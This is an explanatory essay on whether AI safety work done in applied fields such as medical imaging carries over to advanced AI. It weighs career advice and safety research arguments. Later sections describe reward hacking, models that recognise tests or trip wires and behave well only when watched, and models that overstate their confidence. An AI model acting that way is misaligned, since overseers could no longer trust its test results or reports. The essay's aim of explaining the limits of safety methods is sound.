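# Can safety research for advanced AI be done from ordinary applied AI work? The case for and against domain-specific careers

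## The career question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the work of making AI systems unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or the systems' own failures. The term covers jobs that involve quite different daily work. At a company that sells software for reading hospital scans, safety means that the software does not miss tumours. At an AI laboratory, a safety researcher may study whether people could still correct a system more capable than they are. Both jobs use much the same programming and statistics, and a person trained for one could plausibly learn the other.

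An engineer who builds scan-reading software and worries about the laboratory's problem could join an organisation that works on it or apply AI well in the field she knows. Advisers disagree about which she should do. Part of their disagreement is factual, about whether knowing how to make one AI system safe helps with another that does something entirely different.

The laboratory's problem concerns *advanced AI*, meaning general AI systems at least as capable as the best of today's. This includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sets the bar for AGI a little higher, at all or almost all cognitive tasks. It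 also contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A system that only reads chest X-rays is narrow, even if it reads them very well.

People single out advanced AI because of *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would include a future in which people survive but can never regain a say in how things go. One feared route is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as general-purpose systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. By contrast, a hospital can switch off a faulty X-ray reader, though the system can injure many patients before anyone notices.

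### An engineer and her three options

Marta, a hypothetical machine-learning engineer, works at a firm whose software analyzes hospital X-rays. She trains the networks, tests each new version before release and investigates when a hospital reports a mistake. She has come to think advanced AI could go badly wrong, and she wants her work to make that less likely.

Her firm belongs to an *applied domain*, a field in which people put AI to a particular use, such as medical imaging, driving, finance or law. The *dedicated safety field* consists of the laboratory teams, institutes, nonprofits and training programmes whose stated purpose is the safety of advanced AI. Some of those teams are inside *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest of a frontier lab is not part of the safety field, so an engineer who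 joins one to make its models run faster has not moved into safety work.

Marta could stay in her job and do safety work there. She might persuade her manager to let her spend two days a week studying why the software fails, then publish what she finds and hope that people who work on advanced AI can use it.

Or she could stay for now and move later, using the next few years to build *career capital*: the skills, contacts and reputation that make later work possible. *Career capital*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, also includes money in its definition, and the nonprofit's *Our new series on building skills* adds character. She may gain some of these without the others. Three more years at the firm might leave Marta with skill at running large training jobs and enough savings to live on during a badly paid fellowship, but hardly any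 contacts among the people who hire safety researchers. Waiting also means giving up the safety work she would have done in those years, and that loss is greater the sooner advanced AI arrives.

Her remaining option is to move at once, meaning that she starts applying immediately. She may still keep her present job for some time, because the field is small and hard to enter.

### What she already knows about failure

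Marta's job has taught her about two problems that also occupy people who work on advanced AI.

A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that stands in for what people really want and may differ from it. Her firm wants software that finds disease, but it has no independent record of who was ill in a million old X-rays, so it trains the software to agree with the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. Where a radiologist overlooked a small tumour, training rewards the software for overlooking it too. There is a similar gap in training general models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model rewarded for predicting the next word in a text, while its developers want a product that provides accurate and helpful information.

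*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Suppose Marta's training images all show patients standing, with the X-ray beam entering from behind. A new customer runs the software on images from a portable bedside machine. Those patients are lying down and the beam enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. The software may now report enlarged hearts in people whose hearts are normal, even though its code has not changed.

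*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Bengio and colleagues use an example from Marta's field. A developer could take a general-purpose model and train it further on a large collection of radiological images. Her firm could do the same to replace the narrow network it built.

### Three questions that sound like one

Asking whether Marta should stay runs together three questions with separate answers.

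The question of carry-over is whether what Marta learns about safety at the firm applies to advanced AI. Safety knowledge is *domain-general* if it holds whatever people use the AI system for, and *domain-bound* if it depends on the hazards, users and rules of one field. For example, the rule against judging a system by its score on the images it learned from is domain-general, while the knowledge that a missed collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm is domain-bound. Much safety practice mixes the two. Developers in some industries write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Marta could learn how to construct such an argument from X-ray software, but most of her evidence would be about X-rays.

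Another question is access, meaning whether she can do the research without a frontier lab's models and staff. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. A colleague who has already run a similar experiment can also save her months of work. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine its output. Anyone with enough computing power can download such an open-weight model, examine its workings and retrain it. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly a year.

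Finally, would her contribution be larger at the firm than elsewhere? The answer depends on what would happen without her. If a safety institute would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good, her joining adds only the difference between her work and theirs.

The answers can differ. Suppose Marta works out why her software relies on irrelevant marks in the corner of an image, and her explanation holds for any network with the same kind of training. That knowledge carries over, but if researchers most need to know next whether a lab's strongest unreleased model has the same weakness, she cannot find that out in her current job.

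She could equally have access without carry-over. Her firm might switch to an open-weight general model, so that she had the material for serious research on her own machines. If she then spends the year choosing the threshold at which the software raises an alarm for a collapsed lung, she will have done useful work for hospitals but learned very little about advanced AI.

She might have both and still do more by leaving, because she would spend five days a week on the research at a nonprofit, compared with two at the firm. Staying could also be better, for example if the nonprofit has an equally good applicant and nobody else at the firm would work on the problem.

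Her options depend on these answers to different degrees. If none of her findings carry over, staying for good won't reduce the risks of advanced AI through research, though it may still be good for the patients. For staying for now to make sense, only her *skills* need to carry over. Someone who has spent three years tracking down faults in training runs can use that ability at a safety institute even if nothing she learned about X-rays is true of a chatbot. Moving at once depends on whether someone will hire or fund her, and on whether she would then add more than the person who would otherwise get the position or funding. It hardly depends on whether safety knowledge carries over.

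### The same models on both sides

When an applied domain trains its own narrow systems, its safety work is fairly easy to distinguish from safety work on advanced AI, because the two groups work on different systems. The distinction has blurred now that hospitals, banks and law firms often deploy the same general models that safety researchers study.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, which runs on its GPT-5.2 models, in January 2026 and named eight institutions already rolling it out, including Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering (OpenAI, 2026). By September it was integrated with the patient-record system Epic, as Bruce reported in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (2026). Banner Health, which has 33 hospitals, gave more than 55,000 employees a private chatbot that uses Anthropic's technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies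 health systems are betting on* (2026). Boston Children's Hospital began with separate tools for jobs such as documentation and translation. According to OpenAI, it found that approach too fragmented and moved its research, clinical and administrative teams to one internal ChatGPT environment.

The same is true in finance. National Australia Bank has built an assistant for its 40,000 staff on an Anthropic platform, as iTnews reports in *NAB deploys AI for staff called 'Ruby' that is built on Anthropic*. Barclays uses Anthropic's Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, and Anthropic counts the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 as customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work*.

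In law, the overlap is partly hidden. The firm Freshfields says in Business Wire's *Freshfields and Anthropic Team Up to Co-Build AI Legal Workflows* that it has given 5,700 employees access to Claude and uses it daily on client matters. But lawyers who have never opened Claude may also be using it, because specialist legal products such as Harvey and Legora draw on Anthropic's models, as Mondaq's *One Engine, Configured A Thousand Different Ways* explains. Beyond law, more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, according to company figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

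Bengio and colleagues point out that when one model powers many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them. If a hospital engineer traces an error to the model itself, rather than to the hospital's own records or settings, the finding could therefore carry over to a bank that uses the same model, and possibly to safety research.

The labs have taken up domain work. OpenAI has had more than 260 physicians review over 600,000 of its models' outputs and used their feedback in training and in safety measures. Anthropic's head of product for financial services told Mint that the company has done reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, specifically on finance topics (*Anthropic rolls out new Claude financial agents as OpenAI rivalry escalates*).

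How closely people can study a model depends on how they access it. Staff at a hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare can question the model and study its answers, but they cannot inspect its weights. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model from Alibaba, on its own premises. With time and permission, the hospital's engineers could run many of the same experiments on that model as an academic safety researcher.

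Developers also don't reserve their strongest models for the safety field. In May 2026, Anthropic was releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group, which included Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Mint. An engineer at the bank may well have had access to a model that many independent safety researchers could not use.

If Marta's firm replaced its network with a fine-tuned general model, she too would be working on the kind of system that the dedicated safety field studies. How much of it she could examine would depend on whether the firm had downloaded the weights or rented access. She would also need her manager's permission to study behaviour unrelated to X-rays.

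## What career advisers have recommended

Advisers have published advice on AI safety careers for more than ten years, much of it from 80,000 Hours. Hardly any of it is meant for, say, an engineer who wants to study advanced AI from a job in medical imaging. Still, most advisers have had to take some view of applied work, because most people who ask them for help already have an ordinary job or may end up needing one.

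Career advisers have made three different claims for applied AI work. It may be harmless, in that it does not bring dangerous systems closer, it may prepare someone for a later job in safety, or it may be safety work in its own right. Someone who writes software to schedule nurses' shifts is probably doing no harm and may be learning to program well, but her software does nothing to make an advanced AI system safer.

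### A fallback in the technology industry

In an early guide, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), 80,000 Hours mentioned industry mainly as an option for afterwards. Its staff had talked to leading academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first nonprofits to study the problem. Some organisations told them that good researchers had become harder to find than money. The guide advised that readers considering technical work should be able to do well in one of the top 20 graduate programmes in computer science or mathematics.

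The work also carried a professional risk, because most academics did not yet take the subject seriously and a young researcher could spend years on papers that nobody outside a small circle valued. 80,000 Hours said that people who left the field would have quite good options, especially in the technology industry. A doctorate in machine learning, for example, also qualifies someone for applied AI work.

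Here applied work is a fallback that makes a risky career easier to start. The guide does not claim that a researcher who took it would reduce the risks of advanced AI. The interviews were a reasonable way to learn what employers wanted in 2015, but they were weaker evidence about the fallback. Judging that would require a record of what happened to people who took it.

### Critch on standing nearby

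Some people worried about AI were also advised to go into AI research generally, so they would be there to help make it safe. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who later moved into health care, objected to this advice in an email that a correspondent posted as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018). He was writing about capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

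Critch feared that people who had joined AI companies out of concern would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies would fill up with worried employees, and everyone would assume that somebody was handling the problem. He set aside the obvious objection that such work speeds up a dangerous technology.

Critch had seen this among environmentalists. Some studied the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree species and called it work on climate change. When he asked how the results would help, they described a long chain of possible effects or said that one never knows what will turn out to be useful. He had also met climate scientists who seemed to have estimated, at least roughly, their chance of discovering a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. He was happy for society to fund the study of tree roots, as long as nobody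 counted it as climate work.

Before asking for two days a week for research, Marta could ask herself what she expects to find out about her X-ray software, why it should hold for other networks, and which safety team would use it. If she can answer, she has a research plan, though it may fail. If she can say only that the software is AI and its failures are a safety matter, she hasn't shown how her work would help make advanced AI safer.

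Critch gave individuals gentler advice. He did not want to discourage worried people from entering AI research, and he suggested that they attend a good graduate school. He thought they should first learn whatever helped them understand safety, without claiming that this helped anyone else, and contribute once they could. So he accepted general AI research as preparation but was suspicious of it as safety work. One difficulty with this plan is that students who spend years absorbing other people's ideas get little practice at producing their own, and may discover late that they aren't good at it.

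Other advisers have seen more value in ordinary applied AI jobs. They argue that a person who understands the risks can spread concern for safety in a team that has another purpose, particularly if she rises into management. Critch was generalising from conversations in other fields, while his opponents were reasoning about what an employee *could* do. Settling the matter would require finding out what employees concerned about safety had changed at the companies they joined.

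### Self-driving cars as a test case

A commenter under Critch's post doubted that capabilities research and safety research can be neatly separated. The commenter's example was data efficiency, the ability to learn from fewer examples, which could help safety even though it looks like pure capabilities research. If each lesson about what people value requires a huge set of examples, a company in a hurry may cut corners in teaching its system. A system that needs only a handful would reduce that temptation.

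The commenter then made a suggestion much closer to Marta's situation, which was to find an application of AI that has a lot in common with the safety problem and show that it can make money. The commenter proposed self-driving cars, since their mistakes can kill, but saw a mismatch. A car has to decide immediately, while people would probably want an advanced system to take its time and ask them questions when it was unsure what they valued.

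The suggestion was part of a broader idea, that safety-minded people should try to influence which kind of AI wins in the market. The comparison was with C, a programming language whose way of storing text has caused many security holes. Security specialists have built careers on finding and patching them, but someone who wanted secure computers in the 1980s might have achieved more by persuading programmers to use a different language.

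On this view, applied work can itself be safety work, but it benefits advanced AI only if it produces a safer method that other developers then adopt. A carmaker that reduced accidents with better maps of its own city would save lives without meeting this condition. The commenter offered the idea as speculation and gave no case in which a safer technique had spread from an application to AI in general.

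### Is it harmless to build on existing models?

For people who failed to get a safety job, the more immediate worry was whether the jobs they could get would increase the risks from AI. Training the next large model at a frontier lab plainly advances capabilities. The effect of designing the lab's web pages, or of joining a start-up that pays to use the lab's model, is less clear.

Some people on discussion forums recommend working on applications of existing AI and staying away from the frontier. They argue that the danger comes from making the strongest systems stronger, which turning last year's model into a product does not do. They also rule out interface and infrastructure jobs at a company that is advancing capabilities, because the whole company benefits from that work.

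The weak point of this argument is how AI development is funded. In an interview recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that AI companies spend their growing revenue on chips, the extra computing power gives them better models, and the better models bring in more revenue. Customers therefore help to pay for the next frontier model, whatever they use the current one for.

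While Marta's firm trains its own narrow network, it pays the frontier labs nothing. If it rented a general model instead, each scan would add a little to a lab's income. The amount would be tiny beside the revenue of a company like Anthropic, which Todd put at roughly $10 billion a year before its growth sped up in early 2026. Running an open-weight model on the firm's own machines would avoid the fee. If "harmless" means that one engineer's effect is too small to worry about, the advice probably holds. But a bakery job is harmless in the same sense, so harmlessness alone is no reason to recommend a job as a way to make AI safe.

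### Should nearly everyone move?

Some people concerned with the long-term future have concluded that almost everyone who shares that concern, including most biologists, should go into AI work. They believe that most of what matters morally lies in the future, because so many people could live then. Advanced AI could end that future or make it far better, and they think no other danger comes close in importance. In their view, having the wrong skills is seldom a good reason to stay out, because the field also needs project managers, fundraisers, writers and designers.

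The conclusion depends on how large the other risks are, and critics say its supporters dismiss them too quickly. Someone unusually good at preventing nuclear war might reduce the total danger more by doing that, which would also protect the conditions under which people could develop AI carefully. Both sides rely on rough guesses about the probability of extinction, and these can't be checked against data on careers.

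How the argument applies to an engineer in an applied domain depends largely on what counts as AI work. Here it means work that affects whether, when or how people build AGI. Marta has worked in AI for years in the ordinary sense, but her job hardly counts under this definition. She would have to change what she works on, whether or not she changed employer.

### Ordinary jobs as preparation

*AI safety technical research*, an 80,000 Hours career review first published in June 2023, gives applied work a much larger place. According to the review, the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to get a job as one, and software jobs at big technology companies and promising start-ups are useful too. For many people, an ordinary machine-learning job is also the best way to find out whether they would like safety research, much of which consists of the same programming.

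80,000 Hours reported two rough tests from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to hear from anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Marta could try the DeepMind test without leaving her job. At two days a week, 300 hours would take her a little over four months.

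Neither test depends on where the candidate has worked. Her years with X-rays would count only to the extent that they had made her a better engineer. The tests are good evidence of what two employers were looking for at the time, but not of how she would compare with the other applicants. 80,000 Hours warned that a shortage of managers made these jobs hard to get.

The jobs that offer the best preparation may also carry a risk of doing harm. 80,000 Hours thought that the best places to learn machine-learning engineering were probably the leading AI companies, where a newcomer may end up advancing capabilities. It called the risk of doing harm the most important drawback of the career path and advised readers to consult a range of expert opinions before taking such a job. Marta is unlikely to speed up frontier AI development from her firm, but she may also learn more slowly there than she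 would among people who train the largest models.

Besides discussing preparation, the review notes that much valuable research, particularly in universities, is not labelled as safety research. Its examples include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong) and backdoor learning (the study of hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input). Researchers can work on all of these with an image classifier, which gives some support to the idea that Marta could do safety research at her firm.

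This support is for particular topics, though, not for applied work in general. 80,000 Hours told readers to think carefully about how, or whether, a given piece of research would reduce the risks, a question close to the one Critch put to his environmentalists. The review draws on the judgement of 80,000 Hours staff and of three researchers in the field who checked it, and 80,000 Hours described its investigation as medium-depth.

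Another reason to start outside the safety field is that it has too few mentors. In 2023, experienced people in the field advised beginners to find the best mentor they could, and most of the best research mentors were working on something else. A good supervisor in computer vision might teach a student more about running experiments than an overstretched safety researcher could. But because a doctorate takes years, these advisers also recommended choosing a supervisor who would be glad to supervise research relevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems aim at what people intend. A student allowed to work only on tumour detection would learn research skills but lose much of the time she had to apply them to alignment.

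### Information security

Advisers have given security a prominent place in their lists of jobs that reduce AI risk, and it may be the clearest case of applied work that prepares people for safety work. Anyone who steals the weights of a powerful model can run it without the developer's safeguards. AI companies therefore need people who can keep intruders out, and in 2023 they had trouble hiring them.

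A security engineer can learn the trade at a bank. There and in the rest of the industry, she will find a far larger pool of experienced colleagues than a newcomer to AI safety research can expect, and they can teach her even if they have no interest in AI. Much of what she learns, such as how to limit staff access to sensitive files or spot an intruder on a network, would be useful at a frontier lab on her first day.

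An AI lab may be harder to secure than a bank, because its most valuable property is a set of files that a thief can copy, and a government might spend heavily to get them. Some advisers therefore doubt that labs can solve the problem just by hiring from the security industry, and would like specialists to start working early on defences against such attackers. Their case is based partly on hiring difficulties they have seen and partly on an argument about future attacks.

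The same advisers warn against rushing. They think someone who can't find an AI job that suits them may do better to build skills elsewhere and wait for one. That advice was easier to give in 2023, when many of them expected advanced AI to be decades away.

### Tools that reduce risk

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) made a more ambitious case for applied work in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, which studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress. They argued that some AI applications would help people avoid catastrophe, and that people working to reduce existential risk should put more effort into getting those applications built sooner.

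The recommended tools fall into three groups. Tools for judgement would help people understand what is happening and plan for it, as when an AI assistant keeps a government from making a disastrous decision in a fast-moving crisis. Tools for coordination would help groups with different interests reach agreements. Forethought gives the example of automated negotiation, which might help labs or nations find an alternative to racing each other. The third group would address particular dangers, for instance by automating alignment research, so that progress would depend less on the number of human researchers and more on the computing power devoted to it.

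Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that companies will build many of these tools anyway as AI improves, but they think people have some influence over the order in which the tools arrive. Suppose a dependable negotiation tool would normally appear in 2030 and a focused team could have it ready in 2028. Those two years would be crucial if the dangerous period is 2029, but would do very little for safety if it is 2035.

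Developing AI applications faster might also speed up AI in general, since successful products attract money and talent. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) discuss this concern in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*. The risk must vary from tool to tool. A system that automates alignment research would need many of the abilities that automate other AI research, so it seems riskier in this respect than software that helps diplomats compare draft treaties.

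Forethought's case is about the future and will be hard to test before the dangers arrive. It also differs from the argument that a general defence of applied work would need, because Forethought starts from a danger and asks which tool would reduce it, while Marta starts from a tool her firm already sells. Better X-ray software is in none of the three groups. She might have something to offer a team that builds tools for judgement, because she has spent years finding out when an expert should distrust a machine's advice, but she would have to join that team.

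### What short timelines change

In this advice, preparation depends most on how long people have before advanced AI arrives. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours thought AI could transform society by the end of the 2030s, but told readers that this should not much affect whether they did a four-to-six-year doctorate. Their fit for the work mattered more. A student could do useful research during the doctorate, and could drop out if the outlook changed.

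By May 2026 Todd was planning around much shorter periods. In the interview with 80,000 Hours he described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing gains and progress stalls, possibly for decades. He drew partly on trends in revenue and computing power and partly on talks with forecasters and lab employees, some of whom surprised him with how short their timelines were.

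Whether Marta should prepare first depends partly on how long her work can make a difference. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that she could do useful safety research now, or prepare for two years and then do it twice as well. If her work can make a difference for the next ten years, moving now gives her ten years' worth of research, and waiting gives her sixteen, because she works for eight years at double the rate. If she has only three years, moving now gives her three years' worth and waiting gives her two.

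More generally, let *T* be the number of years in which her work can matter, *d* the years she spends preparing and *m* the factor by which preparation improves her work. Preparing first is better when *m*(*T* − *d*) is greater than *T*, or *T* is greater than *md*/(*m* − 1). If two years of preparation would double her output, *T* must be more than four years. If they would improve it by only a fifth, *T* must be more than twelve. People who are already good at their jobs have less to gain from waiting, so Todd advises established people to focus on the short scenarios and younger ones to look a little further ahead.

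Marta doesn't know *T*. If three years and ten years are equally likely, waiting gives her an average of nine years' worth of research and moving now gives her six and a half, although waiting is the worse choice in the three-year case. Todd also reports the argument that short scenarios deserve extra weight because the world would be less prepared in them, so each person's work would count for more. In this example, moving now would be better only if a year of research mattered more than six times as much in the short scenario. Todd takes a position between the two and suggests planning for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from the same month, he recommends asking when one's own impact will peak as well as when AGI will arrive.

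Todd says that someone who has worked their way up in government for ten years might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. But a graduate who started in 2026 would reach that position in 2036, after AI research had been automated in both of his faster scenarios. She would gain some influence earlier, but the example supports long preparation only if progress turns out to be slow.

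In October 2026 his colleague Rob Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours (2026), gave more urgent advice. He asked readers to reassess whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, or to keep it from going badly. If it was not, they should "move immediately", which leaves very little room for preparation. Under this rule, Marta could stay at her firm only if her research there were already the best contribution she could make.

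### Advice for people who are not AI specialists

Todd thinks many people outside AI have wrongly concluded that only technical researchers can help. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often said their biggest shortage was of operations staff, who manage people, keep accounts and hire. They also needed communicators, and Todd sees a large need for people in government and policy. He adds that someone who prefers to stay in global health should think hard about how AI could help there.

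Todd recommends trying to move within about three months by taking a short course on the field, choosing a type of role, asking people at likely employers what they need, applying widely and finishing a piece of work to show employers. 80,000 Hours has seen people make dramatic changes this quickly, but these examples don't show how many others tried and failed. Todd also acknowledges that there are many applicants for each place. The survey is firmer evidence, though it measures what employers lack, not an outsider's chance of being hired.

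If no offer comes, he suggests spending one or two years learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as at a start-up, a government office or a charity with a different purpose. This advice supports applied work as preparation, but only for a limited time. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, lists the skills he expects to become more valuable as AI improves. They include judgement in messy real situations and work that makes AI systems more useful, such as reviewing the code they write. Marta's investigations of hospital complaints would probably qualify.

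Todd also suggests that people who stay in their current jobs donate, explain the risks to others and help build political support for a pause in AI development. He believes donations would help because METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, told him it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two of them in the next quarter. An X-ray engineer could do all of this in her evenings, but it isn't safety research and doesn't require her knowledge of X-rays.

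## Arguments about whether safety knowledge carries over between fields

Most career advisers expect engineering skill to carry over from applied work to safety research. They say less about whether findings carry over, which matters more to Marta if she wants to stay at her firm for good. Researchers have argued about findings more directly, usually while deciding what to study or what "AI safety" should cover.

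### Failures that ordinary and advanced systems share

The argument for studying safety in ordinary systems runs as follows:

1. Ordinary AI systems already fail because of proxy objectives, distribution shift and unsafe exploration, which means trying out actions with dangerous consequences.
2. These failures have general causes that don't depend on the task.
3. The same causes will operate in advanced systems.
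4. Therefore, people can learn to prevent such failures in advanced systems by studying ordinary ones.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly specified goals, which they thought had led to needless speculation. They proposed studying accidents instead, meaning cases where a designer has a certain task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results.

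The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a fictional robot that cleans an office. Its designer may give it the wrong objective. If she rewards it only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect). If she rewards it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). Or she may know what she wants but be unable to check it often enough, a problem Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to judge every object. Even with the right objective, the learning may go wrong. The robot may try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use harsh cleaning materials in an office because they worked well in a factory (distribution shift).

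Someone might object to premise 2 that a bad objective is just one designer's mistake. Amodei and colleagues answered that such mistakes have common causes. If the robot's camera shows only part of the office, no designer can reward the robot directly for a clean office. She has to reward something measurable, such as how little dirt the camera detects. Marta has the same problem when she trains her software to agree with radiologists' reports.

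"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests that solutions might transfer. A painting robot and a cleaning robot do different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture, so a system might learn a general penalty for disturbance in one job and keep it in the next. The simplest penalty grows with *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state, *s*ₜ, and its starting state, *s*₀. This fails because it also gives the robot a reason to stop people from moving things. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can itself be dangerous if the robot is holding a heavy box, so anyone who uses the general penalty still has to know what kind of inaction is safe in the particular job.

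Applying the mathematics of distribution shift also requires local knowledge. Let *x* be an X-ray image and *y* whether the heart is enlarged, and let *p*₀ describe the training data and *p*₁ the data at a new hospital. Suppose that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*₁(*y*|*x*), so that the same image implies the same chance of an enlarged heart in both places. Engineers can then correct for a different mix of images by weighting each training example by *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that a type of image three times as common at the new hospital counts three times as much.

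Marta's bedside machine breaks that condition because it makes normal hearts look large. To use made-up numbers, a large heart shadow might mean disease in 80% of standing patients but only 40% of those lying down. Reweighting the old images won't reveal this. If the network can recognise bedside images as a separate type, the condition may hold, but *p*₀(*x*) is then zero for them and she has no examples to reweight. Amodei and colleagues warned that the condition is untestable, since engineers typically have few or no correct answers from the new site. The formula is the same in every field, but Marta has to know how the hospital takes its X-rays to see that it fails here.

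Her software also lets her study only some of the problems on their list. It reports findings to a doctor and takes no actions of its own, so it can't explore unsafely or damage its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues expected such systems to have relatively little potential for harm and worried more about systems that act directly on the world.

Premise 3 was a prediction. The Robot Report quotes Olah as calling the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The paper did well as a research agenda. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits it with setting the field's early technical agenda, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its categories eight years later.

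It is less clear whether the solutions transfer. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes follow-up work in very simple simulated worlds, where one method, which treats the designer's stated reward as incomplete, avoided side effects to some degree. But the paper also concludes that an agent must understand the value of everything around it to avoid side effects in general, which would be hard to learn from such simple worlds.

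"Scalable oversight" now refers to a harder problem than it did in 2016, when the difficulty was that people lacked the time to check a robot's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a research area that deals with models whose knowledge or abilities exceed their supervisors', a problem that more time alone would not solve.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), who study accidents, made a different criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compared three of the five problems with real cases, including two fatal car crashes that American investigators attributed largely to a company's poor safety culture and a driver's excessive trust in automation. They concluded that researchers should derive safety problems from real cases and pay more attention to engineering practice and to everyone a system affects.

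Raji and Dobbe chose a few cases to fit the categories, so they can show that a technical list leaves out some causes, but not how often those causes matter. Their criticism also weakens premise 3 less than it might seem to, because managers who neglect to watch their test drivers could also neglect to read the logs of an advanced model. In that case, a lesson about managers, rather than a technical one, would carry over from cars to advanced AI.

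### What may be different about advanced AI

Amodei and colleagues conceded that developers of fairly simple systems can often correct a hacked reward afterwards. An advertising system with a faulty feedback loop loses some revenue until somebody replaces it. People who doubt that safety knowledge carries over are worried about systems that nobody could correct in this way. Their argument can be put like this:

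1. The usual safety methods depend on honest test results, on judges who can recognise a bad output, and on the chance to repair a system after it fails.
2. Advanced systems may deceive their testers, may do work that nobody can check, and may fail in ways that allow no second attempt.
3. A method's success where its conditions hold is weak evidence that it will work where they don't.
4. Therefore, success with ordinary systems tells us little about whether the same methods will make advanced systems safe.

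Marta's job meets all three conditions. She tests each version on images kept out of training, and her network cannot tell when it is being tested. If the test images resemble the hospital's, the score is a fair estimate of performance. A model that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests. More test images would make Marta's estimate more precise, but they would not reveal a model that treats all tests differently from real use. Amodei and colleagues noted a similar problem with their own proposal for trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone. A sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap, avoid it and do harm elsewhere that is less obvious.

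Someone who works on software for detecting tumours in scans can find out whether it was right. A radiologist can look at the scan again, the patient can have a more detailed one, or a tumour can show up a year later. If an advanced model proposed a design for its own successor, there might be no comparable way to check the design.

A level of reliability that is acceptable when errors can be corrected may be far too low when there is no second attempt. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99.9% is three nines. Suppose Marta's software has three nines and reads 1,000 scans, with independent errors. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A hospital might accept that, because doctors can catch the error or treat the patient later.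 If a single error meant permanent catastrophe, 63% would be unacceptable, and so would the roughly 10% chance that remains with a fourth nine. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that for existential risks, there is no level of reliability at which developers can stop improving.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, accept much of this but still think ordinary safety work can be useful. They distinguish safety from *existential safety*, which for them means preventing human extinction. They thought the AI systems in use in 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity. A self-driving car could still kill someone, and a way of preventing that would improve existential safety if it also worked for much more powerful systems. If it stopped working as systems improved, people might keep trusting it, and their false sense of security could lead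 to existential safety problems later.

One of the 29 research directions Critch and Krueger discuss is calibrated confidence reports, which Marta could study at her firm. If her software gives 90% confidence to 1,000 findings, about 900 of them should be correct. She might develop a procedure that achieves this for X-rays and publish it as a general safety technique. But if someone applied it to a model that could gain by overstating its confidence, the reports might look calibrated during testing and mislead people afterwards. Critch and Krueger treat the question of which techniques will generalise as an important research topic in itself. They call the overlap between existential safety and present-day problems "a feature, not a bug", because it gives researchers something to collaborate on.

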